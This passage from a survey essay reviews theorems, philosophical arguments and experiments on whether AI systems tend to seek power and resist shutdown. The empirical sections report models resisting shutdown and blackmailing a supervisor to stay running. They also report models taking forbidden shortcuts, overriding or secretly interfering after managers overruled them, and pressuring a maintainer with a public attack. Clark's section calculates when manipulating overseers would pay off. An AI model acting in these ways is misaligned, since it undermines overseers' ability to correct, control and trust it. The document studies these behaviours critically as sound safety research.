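*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument applies to any decision procedure that is "retargetable", whether or not it is optimal. Retargetable means that swapping the values of the outcomes can change the procedure's choice from the smaller set to the larger one. If every setting that leads to the smaller set has *n* such swaps, and these all produce different settings, then the settings that lead to the larger set outnumber the others by at least *n* to 1. This accounts for the ratios of 3 to 1 and 99 to 1 in the example, whereas the earlier theorem showed only that at least as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

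If the machine is badly built and always chooses the outcome it values least, it still goes to a room in 18 of the 24 orders, because shutdown has the lowest value in the other 6. If it ignores its values and picks one of the four outcomes at random, it goes to a room 75% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to a machine that always presses the first button, whatever its goal, because that machine is not retargetable.

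This makes it hard to use the count to support the necessity claim, which is about highly intelligent systems. The same 75% applies to a machine that reliably chooses the option it ranks lowest, and such a machine is hardly intelligent. In Turner and Tadepalli's account, ability matters because it determines which outcomes an agent can reach. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can train it to leave. Suppose a better algorithm can get the key in the first room, and can also explore three more rooms and get a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two items' values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that more impressive algorithms will be more retargetable. They predicted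 that, for most reward functions, sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that tend to seek power.

The conclusion also depends on what the agent assigns values to. Suppose four of the player's five possible first actions in *Montezuma's Revenge* are fatal. An agent that values the actions themselves, rather than their results, will choose a fatal one under four-fifths of the ways of assigning values, but an agent that values where it ends up will usually survive.

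Turner and Tadepalli wrote that their results don't prove that people will build misaligned agents that seek power. The results are irrelevant or less worrying if the AI's aims agree with people's, if its decisions aren't retargetable, or if it is retargetable only over actions. The second exception might apply only in part, because an AI might be retargetable in some respects and not others. Customers want an assistant that will take on any task they choose, but they don't need the way it treats its off switch to change with the task.

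### Goals that fit the training

Developers train an AI rather than choosing its goals at random, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether the counting argument still holds for the goals that remain. They called these the training-compatible goals, meaning the reward functions for which everything the agent did in training was optimal.

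The set of goals compatible with an agent's training can contain very different goals. In the game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. Getting the coin and reaching the end were both goals compatible with that training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on and can't return to any state it saw in training. Swapping the rewards of states that the agent has never visited doesn't change what was optimal in training, so the swapped goals are training-compatible too. The earlier counting argument then applies. If the agent is patient enough and there are *n* states it can reach and keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

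In their model, the machine collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect other rewards repeatedly. At *γ* = 0.9, entering a room at once and staying there forever is worth ten times the room's reward per step. If shutdown gave 4 and the laboratory gave 3 per step, the machine would therefore choose the laboratory, which is worth 30 in total. The proof requires that no reward is negative. If the three rooms gave −1, −2 and −3 per step and shutdown gave 0, the machine would shut down at once.

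The other simplifying assumptions Krakovna and Kramar listed are that the number of states and actions is finite, that the agent learns a goal in training, and that this goal is chosen at random from the training-compatible ones. The proof also requires that the agent never encountered shutdown in training. If developers had trained it to accept shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with another state's might produce a goal that training had ruled out, and the proof would no longer work as it stands.

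Turner thought the assumption that a network learns a random training-compatible goal was wrong, not just unproven. The evidence came from a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner. A goal compatible with that training could favor any behavior in new mazes, where the cheese could be elsewhere. Very few such goals would send the mouse to the top right or make it look for cheese, yet the network tended to do both. Turner had predicted this by supposing that the network would develop motivations related to whatever had usually accompanied reward.

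One of the pair replied that the set isn't meant to predict behaviour in general, and that it can still predict power-seeking even if it can't predict where a mouse will go. This is possible, since avoiding shutdown might be useful for most of the motivations Turner had in mind. But the figure of *n*/(*n* + 1) comes from the same random choice of goal that predicted the mouse's behaviour so badly, so a prediction that trained agents will avoid shutdown needs other support, such as evidence about which goals training produces.

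### Turner's warnings

In that exchange, Turner wrote that he regretted spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking work. A note added to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* in May 2023 calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims" but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AIs pursue what people intend.

Turner objected that the post gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal, and the agent chooses whatever earns the most reward. In training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust a network, making some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. The resulting network may never represent reward or try to get it, just as a dog trained with biscuits may still sit on command when there are none. So even if avoiding shutdown is optimal for 99% of reward functions,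 training with 99% of them wouldn't necessarily produce a network that avoids shutdown.

In his note, Turner describes the 2022 paper as more realistic about reward functions because it is about how changing the reward changes what training produces. But to apply the paper's theorem to a particular training method, somebody has to show that the method is retargetable towards outcomes that require power. Turner and Tadepalli only speculated that this is true for large real systems.

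### Formal results from 2025 and 2026

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) makes a stronger claim than Turner and colleagues did. In its model, an AI can be sure of avoiding shutdown only by confronting the people in charge of it. The paper concludes that for almost all reward functions an optimal AI will avoid or prevent shutdown. It interprets the earlier theorem as showing that the share of exceptions is smaller than any positive number. But in the example with three rooms the exceptions are a quarter of all orders, and with *n* rooms they are 1/(*n* + 1), which is tiny only when there are a great many rooms. The paper conjectures that its result extends to real AIs. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the power-seeking theorems don't establish a version of instrumental convergence strong enough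 to support fears of a catastrophe.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies a goal designed to leave the off switch alone. It gives an AI several utility functions in order of priority, with its ordinary task last. The AI considers a lower priority only when its options tie on all the higher ones, so no benefit to the task, however large, can outweigh preserving the off switch. By contrast, enough extra wins could outweigh the chess robot's penalty for harming people. The paper proves that, in a single-step version of the problem, the optimal policy is to wait for the human and keep the switch working. The proof covers settings where simply maximising expected reward would fail.

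No agent in such a model can be more capable than an optimal one, so this agent is a counterexample to the claim that every highly capable agent must resist being switched off. The same paper shows that preserving human control doesn't guarantee that the AI will do good. The AI could leave the switch alone and still cause harm if nobody switched it off in time.

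## Philosophers on whether the usefulness of power predicts its pursuit

Bostrom took the usefulness of his convergent values to imply that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Philosophers have since argued over whether that follows, and over how much power such agents would want. Power could be useful for most goals without most agents seeking it, just as most people would find it useful to speak Mandarin but most never try to learn it. Many people want a promotion without wanting to run the country, and an agent could likewise seek some power without seeking control over humanity.

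### Carlsmith's case that planners will seek power

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made one of the most detailed cases for expecting AIs to seek power. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he circulated as a draft in April 2021, is only about machines that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and have strategic awareness. A machine with strategic awareness understands, roughly, what it could do with more power over people and its surroundings.

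A machine like this wouldn't fail to notice that power is useful. Carlsmith thinks power is useful almost by definition. If a machine does things nobody intended in pursuit of a problematic goal, he argues, it will generally have an incentive to gain power and keep it, other things being equal. His full argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build machines of this kind.
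2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects.

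If each of the six premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 26% likely (0.8^6). That would still be an enormous risk, so the argument can matter a great deal to someone who thinks its conclusion is probably false.

The second premise could hold even if nobody wants a power-seeking machine. Carlsmith considers whether planning agents will be more useful than other systems, whether the available techniques will favour them, and whether planning might emerge as a by-product of sophistication. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, which uses his account of the threat, leaves open whether advanced AI will be agentic by default.

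The argument needs its fourth premise to make the usefulness of power a reason to expect its pursuit. Strategic awareness and planning partly support this step, because they rule out machines that don't notice what power could do for them or can't act on it. But the phrase "other things being equal" leaves out the disadvantages of getting power, which could be large for a machine with watchful operators.

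### Wanting a thing and going after it

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), focuses on what an agent must give up to gain power. He agrees that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway. When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources, they may mean that resources would be useful to it, or that it would be rational for it to pursue them. The first claim is easier to defend, but only the second predicts what the AI will do.

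One reply is that a superintelligence could get wealth and technology at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is partly right, since a machine that hated to spend a second away from calculating pi would count any other project as a high cost. But greater ability also makes projects shorter and less likely to fail. If a person needs thirty years to make a billion and a machine needs an afternoon, the machine gives up less of whatever else it wanted to do.

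Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one familiar account, promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved. Even a tiny increase in probability would then count, though it would be a poor reason to expect anyone to act.

### What random desires favour

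Gallow asks which acts are likely from an imagined superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are unknown. Sia's desires give a score to every way the world might turn out, as far as Sia can tell. Gallow treats these scores as random and independent of one another. They all have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above it as below it. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected score.

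If Sia has only two acts to choose from and no later choices, it is equally likely to prefer either, because every set of desires that favours one act has a mirror image that favours the other. With three or more acts, Sia tends to prefer those that leave less to chance, provided all the scores follow the same bell curve. Suppose the first act has a certain result, the second has an even chance of two results, and the third has an even chance of four. Sia chooses them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. This is because Sia picks the act with the highest expected score, and a certain result is more often very good or very bad than a gamble, which mixes good results with bad ones and so usually has a middling expected score.

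This doesn't favour power in particular. Gallow points out that a machine can't know in advance what it will choose once it is more intelligent, so improving itself may leave more to chance. He also proves that when Sia faces *n* acts, it chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2^(*n* − 1). That minimum is 25% for three acts, 12.5% for four and below 0.1% for eleven, so the guarantee is weak in decisions with many options.

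If Sia has later choices to make, it also leans towards keeping them open. Suppose somebody offers it ten prizes, one a day, and it can keep only one. If it values them independently and at random, it likes the first one best only 10% of the time, so it waits the other 90%. This is close to what Turner and colleagues' theorems imply about a machine in a hallway with many rooms.

Sia also leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose it will later choose between a red box and a blue box, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose the red one. If it keeps its current desires, it gets whichever box it prefers. Sia may also care whether its desires change, so it may score the red box differently after a change. There are then three possible outcomes, and keeping its desires lets Sia choose the better of two of them. If all three scores come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its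 desires with probability two-thirds.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. That doesn't contradict Gallow, who claims only that in many decisions Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. But in his calculation, he assumes that Sia judges the change by its current desires.

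Gallow doesn't think a preference for more choices is a preference for survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Only one of its eleven possible plans takes the safe option immediately. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, it has a ten-in-eleven chance of pulling the trigger in the first round, because doing so can lead to more choices.

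The example depends on Gallow letting Sia's desires cover which act it chose as well as what happened afterwards, so that surviving one round and surviving two can have completely different scores. If Sia cared only about what it could do while alive, and had the same things to do however many rounds it had survived, another round would only add a risk of death. Gallow allows the wider desires because real agents can have them. A machine that loves calculating pi might not want to interrupt its work to take over the world, even if that would help it calculate more digits later.

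He also warns that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. So even if Sia were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might well do neither. It also isn't clear that extermination would be the more likely of the two, because other agents force decisions on us, and a world without people might leave Sia with fewer choices to make.

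Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument. He thinks it fair to suspect that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something else, and to doubt that a machine must have desires at all. His results are therefore strong evidence against inferring catastrophe from ignorance about what an AI wants. They are much weaker evidence about any AI that a company has trained, because its desires could make it more or less inclined than Sia to seek power.

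### Comparing two kinds of power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of what Gallow rejects. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (June 2025), he defines power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are. An agent in a more powerful position can bring about a wider range of probabilities. He offers four ways to define "wider" precisely, and asks which position an agent would choose if its goals were random.

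The most demanding definition requires that an agent become better able to bring about any of the possible outcomes. Suppose a factory will make pens, pencils or rulers. In a junior post, an agent can give any one product a 50% chance and leave the other two with 25% each. In a senior post, it can give any one product an 80% chance and leave the other two with 10% each. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the three products prefers the senior post. An agent in the junior post that wants only rulers would accept up to a 37.5% risk of getting nothing for a chance at the senior post.

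A less demanding definition requires only that the better position offer everything the other does and something more. Suppose the junior post now lets an agent choose pens or pencils, and the senior post adds rulers. The third of agents that like rulers best take the senior post. The rest are indifferent, so if each tosses a coin, two-thirds of all agents end up in the senior post. Under the other two definitions, it doesn't matter which products are on offer, only whether one range would fit inside the other after swapping the product labels. A random agent is then at least as likely to choose the wider range as the narrower one, and under the stricter of the two definitions it is more likely to.

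Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate the idea that survival, information and resources are convergent. If a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, survival adds options and takes none away. But if results include how they came about, as they do in Gallow's model, being alive and idle is a different result from being dead, and Sia might prefer to be dead. Tarsney calls his assumption an idealisation. He also accepts that the two definitions without relabelling rarely if ever apply exactly, since almost every real choice closes off some possibilities.

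Often no definition of power can determine which of two positions is more powerful. Suppose a company will assign a machine one of four tasks by lottery, with one ticket for each task. It offers the machine either a veto or two extra tickets for one task. The veto removes one task and leaves the other three equally likely. The extra tickets raise one task's chance to three in six and lower each other task's chance to one in six. Which option is worth more depends on how the machine values the tasks.

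| Value of the four tasks to the machine | Expected value with the veto | Expected value with the extra tickets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

A machine that is easy to please will take the veto to avoid the one bad task, while one that is hard to please will take the tickets to try to get the one good task. Someone who knows nothing about the machine's goals can't predict its choice. Tarsney uses options like these to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer, unless we know more about where their goals come from. An average over many goals, such as Turner and colleagues' POWER, gives every position a number, but whether the veto or the tickets score higher depends on how many easy-to-please goals go into the average.

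The difficulty disappears if the machine can choose its task. Every machine in the table then gets 1. The easy-to-please machine gains nothing over the veto, but the hard-to-please one gets twice what it would with the extra tickets, and would accept up to a 50% risk of getting nothing in order to choose for itself. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent prefers any other position to absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

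The prediction that AIs will seek power is therefore stronger if some of them have a good chance of gaining almost complete control. They might still not try if they already expected to do well without it, or if they would have to risk or give up a lot. Today, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and rules out a quiet life. In a world like this, we may learn little about what AIs will do from the fact that power is useful.

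Even absolute power in this sense doesn't have to come at other people's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power to get its way limits the others'. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means disempowering someone else. He also points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a good answer to anyone reassured by Gallow's point that a lean towards seeking power doesn't make it likely, but it doesn't show that the chance is anywhere near 50%.

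### How much power would an AI want?

An AI could seek power but want only a little of it. In the June 2026 paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad argues that Carlsmith's case needs a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue some things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want to be paid, but far fewer would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this isn't only because they expect to fail.

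This may be more than Carlsmith needs. His fourth premise requires only that some misaligned machines seek power in high-impact ways. If developers deployed a hundred independently designed machines, each with a 1% chance of wanting control over humanity, there would be a 63% chance that at least one wanted it. Real machines with similar designs wouldn't be independent, and one that wanted control might not get it. But Thorstad also criticises the usual argument for the premise, which is that power serves most goals.

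Those who expect AI to seek power often argue from misalignment as well. They claim that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue something to the point of disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that an agent would be misaligned even if it only valued people drinking green tea slightly too much. The second claim therefore requires severe misalignment. The agent might care far too little about disempowering people, or it might value its own goal so much that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the harm. Omohundro's chess robot had the latter fault when it fought off the roboticist to win 50,000 more games.

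Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goal. One agent was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, so it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But these agents were very simple, and he expects such mistakes to become rarer as training covers more situations. Language models also know a great deal about what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

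This answer is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want. A machine can understand what people mean without caring about it, and Thorstad himself notes that a machine that wanted to disempower humanity wouldn't help its cause by telling us. His criticism of the argument is stronger than his reassurance, because anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain why training would leave a very large error. The example of an agent with a bucket on its head doesn't explain this.

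Thorstad thinks the theorems don't supply the missing claim either, because they are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which a machine could do without controlling humanity. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this in their paper. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier working paper of his, also challenged Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of regions.

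Thorstad also thinks that counting goals can prove too much. Suppose the machine that can shut down or enter one of three rooms has its shutdown option replaced with "Dreamland", a place it can never leave, where it can settle into any of 97 harmless activities such as counting sheep. Counting favoured the rooms over shutdown by 3 to 1, but it now favours Dreamland over the rooms by 97 to 3. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, designers can prevent the danger by building a Dreamland. If a sophisticated machine would regard all 97 activities as much the same, then the number of outcomes is a poor guide to behaviour, including in the original shutdown case.

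A defender could say that the rooms lead to real differences in the world, which a goal is likely to be about, whereas 97 ways of counting sheep do not. That is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals machines will have, and the theorem was supposed to work without such an assumption. Tarsney's lottery needs the same kind of information.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on other arrangements of them. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. In 18 of the 24 ways of assigning those numbers to the four acts, one of the crimes has the highest value. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Krakovna and Kramar took training into account, but they still drew the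 goal at random from those that fitted the training.

Thorstad expects that even a superintelligence with far less than perfect moral training would conclude that it should switch itself off rather than disempower humanity. This expectation needs as much support as the claim he is attacking, because a machine might reach that conclusion and not care. His main point is that the leading arguments fail to show that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, and it doesn't depend on this expectation.

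### An incentive without random goals

*The Veto Variable*, an August 2026 paper by Aaron Kingsley Clark, starts with a machine that already has a goal, rather than one whose goal is picked at random. The machine needs time to achieve its goal and works under people who can stop it or change the goal. Suppose it would achieve *X* on average if nobody intervened. If people intervene with probability *v*, and an intervention reduces what it achieves by *L* on average, then its expected achievement is *X* − *vL*. With everything else held fixed, a lower *v* raises this expected achievement, whatever the goal is.

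For example, suppose a theorem prover would find 1,000 theorems without interference, there is a 10% chance that its operators intervene, and an intervention would reduce that number by 400. The expected number is then 960. If the prover could halve the chance of intervention without diverting any effort from finding theorems, the expected number would rise to 980.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions. One condition is that the machine's goal is "settled", which in this paper means that the machine expects intervention neither to teach it about its goal nor to correct its mistakes. If each intervention meant 400 fewer theorems but caught an error that would have ruined 600, the prover would want its operators to keep watching. The argument also doesn't cover goals that the machine can achieve without continuing to run. Gallow's objections to counting goals don't apply,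 but this is partly because the paper excludes many of the desires that made Sia hard to predict. The argument doesn't show how many real machines meet the conditions. Clark conjectures that settled goals are the default, but grants that current evidence is against this.

A good goal may not remove the incentive to seek power. A machine that aims at human welfare can't gain by killing everyone, but it might gain by manipulating the few people who can override it. Clark puts their number at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion. If the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare, weighted equally, and manipulation counts as a harm only to the people manipulated, then manipulating all 20,000 would lower the total by at most about 2.5 millionths. A small benefit to everyone else could outweigh that. The result changes if the goal forbids manipulation outright, or if it includes the loss to everyone whose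 overseers no longer have real control.

This weakens the comparison with the bank robber. A machine with scruples about harming people might refuse to rob them but still take away their control if it expected that to make them better off.

Clark concedes to Gallow that the argument gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Suppose the theorem prover is considering a campaign to persuade its operators to leave it alone. The campaign takes time in which it could prove five theorems, and has a 50% chance of saving 20. But with probability *p* the operators notice and intervene at once, and the prover would then lose 500 theorems instead of the 40 it already expected to lose. On average the campaign gains it 0.5 × 20 − 5 − 460*p*, or 5 − 460*p*, theorems. At *p* = 0.1 it would lose 41 theorems on average, so it doesn't campaign. Fewer interventions would be equally useful to the prover whatever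 the value of *p*, but it would campaign only if *p* were below about 1.1%.

The incentive can also be too small to matter. If the prover behaves so well that its operators have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of intervening, its expected loss is just 0.4 of a theorem, and any campaign that reduced its output by more than that would not be worthwhile.

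## What AI systems have done in tests and in use

A machine may have an incentive to seek power and still not seek it, so since 2025 researchers have been putting AI models in situations where power would be useful and observing what they do. A single highly intelligent system that sees a way to gain power and does not take it would refute the claim that such systems must seek power.

The weaker claim, that AIs tend to seek power, is harder to test because a good experiment has to distinguish between several reasons a model might resist being switched off. The model may be protecting its ability to reach its goal, as the instrumental reading predicts. It may also have taken its instructions to mean that it should carry on regardless, or it may be playing a role, since language models learn from human writing in which AIs often resist being shut down.

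### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller and two colleagues tried to do this with ordinary office jobs. In Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), *Instrumental Choices*, ten models each did seven jobs, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget or finishing an analysis before the company retired the computer. Every job had an official procedure and a shortcut, which might mean taking another team's credits or interfering with the controls that would end the model's work. Each model did each job three times under eight conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Six of the conditions compare as follows:

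| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
| --- | --- |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but the job is critical | 4 |
| Policy is vague about the shortcut | 14 |
| Policy allows the shortcut, which is useful | 17 |
| Policy allows the shortcut, which is useless | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official procedure is blocked | 37 |

When policy allowed the shortcut, the models took it 17 times if it helped with the job and once if it didn't. A model that pursued extra resources or a longer life for their own sake should have taken it about equally often in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the models pursued them as means. These 18 cases, out of 86 in total, broke no rule.

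Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. In one such run, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits out of another team's budget and noted that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it, and left the job unfinished. A review of the individual runs confirmed 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official procedure first.

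GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut in 168 runs each. They might still take it occasionally, since a model that takes it 1% of the time has an 18% chance of avoiding it in all 168 runs. But GPT-5.5 left a limit in place that another model had removed, which counts against the necessity claim. A defender can answer that GPT-5.5 isn't intelligent enough for the claim to apply. Defenders can say the same of any machine built so far, which makes the claim hard to test before it matters.

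Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Such large differences between leading companies' models suggest that whether a model takes shortcuts depends on its training as well as its ability.

### Resisting shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told the models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority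 over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad thinks the problem lies largely with Grok 4, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs where the user had told the models to comply, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly every time. Thorstad's stronger reservations are that the models were tested on only one task and that no one would have been harmed if they had carried on with it.

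Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority, since the user had asked them both to finish the maths and to accept shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), they rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions. They counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, which was a stricter standard than Palisade's.

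| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The user warns of a possible shutdown and says to comply | 84% |
| The user adds that complying matters more than the maths | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the maths is finished | 100% |

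The clearer instructions also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped working altogether, interpreting that as accepting a shutdown. With the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to resist in 500 runs. Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording had worked less well, and Google DeepMind found the same when it tried them, so a small change in phrasing can matter a great deal.

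Gemini did not resist being wiped, and it did not go on resisting after the maths was done. A model that valued its survival for its own sake should have done both. The evidence would be stronger if Gemini had clearly believed the threat, but in the version without a warning, its reasoning in a third of the non-compliant runs raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

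These results count against survival as a final goal, but they are what we would expect if survival were an instrumental one. Shutdown stops the maths, so a model that puts the maths first has a reason to avoid it until the maths is finished. One reader of the post made roughly this point, arguing that the models had seen that staying on would help but cared more about explicit instructions than about the task. One of the investigators replied that a narrow explanation was enough, namely that the model has a job and notices that this particular shutdown will prevent it from doing that job. The reader answered that this was exactly the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, since nearly any job gives a model such a reason to avoid shutdown.

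The two explanations are compatible. Ambiguous instructions explain why the model put the maths first, and the instrumental reading explains why that priority led it to resist shutdown. The investigator and the reader disagreed about what to expect next. The investigator thought that if developers can tell a model in plain words what takes priority, and it obeys, then avoiding the worst long-term subgoals becomes fairly manageable. The reader doubted that anyone could list in advance every harmful thing that might help with a task. The experiment supports the investigator on shutdown, but it didn't test any other harmful behaviour.

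### Playing a part

In Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model could work out from a fictional company's email that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other companies also took harmful actions in the study's scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

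Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in the longer version of that post, trace this behaviour mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. Given email and tools instead, the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing. It treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. The behaviour resembles what Omohundro predicted for his chess robot, but this explanation fits Drexler's suggestion that human writing was one possible source of self-preserving behaviour.

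They have two kinds of evidence for this. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude. They also trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although nobody had written the stories with blackmail in mind.

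This makes the blackmail weaker evidence that goals lead to self-preservation, but it is still evidence. A fictional AI that blackmails someone to stay switched on usually does so because it has something left to do, and a model that imitates the character may imitate the reasoning too. The threat is equally harmful to the supervisor if it comes from a science fiction plot, but its source affects how likely the behaviour is to recur. If the model is playing a role, developers can hope to give it a better one, whereas a reason that follows from having almost any goal will still apply when the goal changes.

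The forecast based on roles has done well on this test so far. Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in it. However, a good score doesn't always mean that a model behaves well in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later Claude models did.

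*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, the follow-up by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, looked for new failures. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent at an AI company that is about to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has already objected, and its managers have overruled it. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6 overrode its managers and told them so in 13 of 20 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7.

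Those are the two models that never took a shortcut in the office jobs, so a model that behaves well in one setting may not behave well in another. But the scenario is poor evidence about power, because the agents were mostly acting on a concern for another model's welfare, which the scenario had supplied by giving them a history of objecting. Lynch and colleagues also warn that they searched for setups that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so the rates shouldn't be used to rank models. In 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs, its output mentioned that it might be in a test.

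In one case that was not a test, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure them into changing their mind. This is a single incident, and the agent could have learned the tactic from the many online quarrels in its training data.

### Does reinforcement learning increase it?

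Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching goals, so it might be expected to bring out power-seeking when a goal gives the model reason to seek power. Yufei He and colleagues examined this in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), using their benchmark InstrumentalEval, which has 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and hiding unwanted behaviour. The model writes what it would do, and a second model judges the answer.

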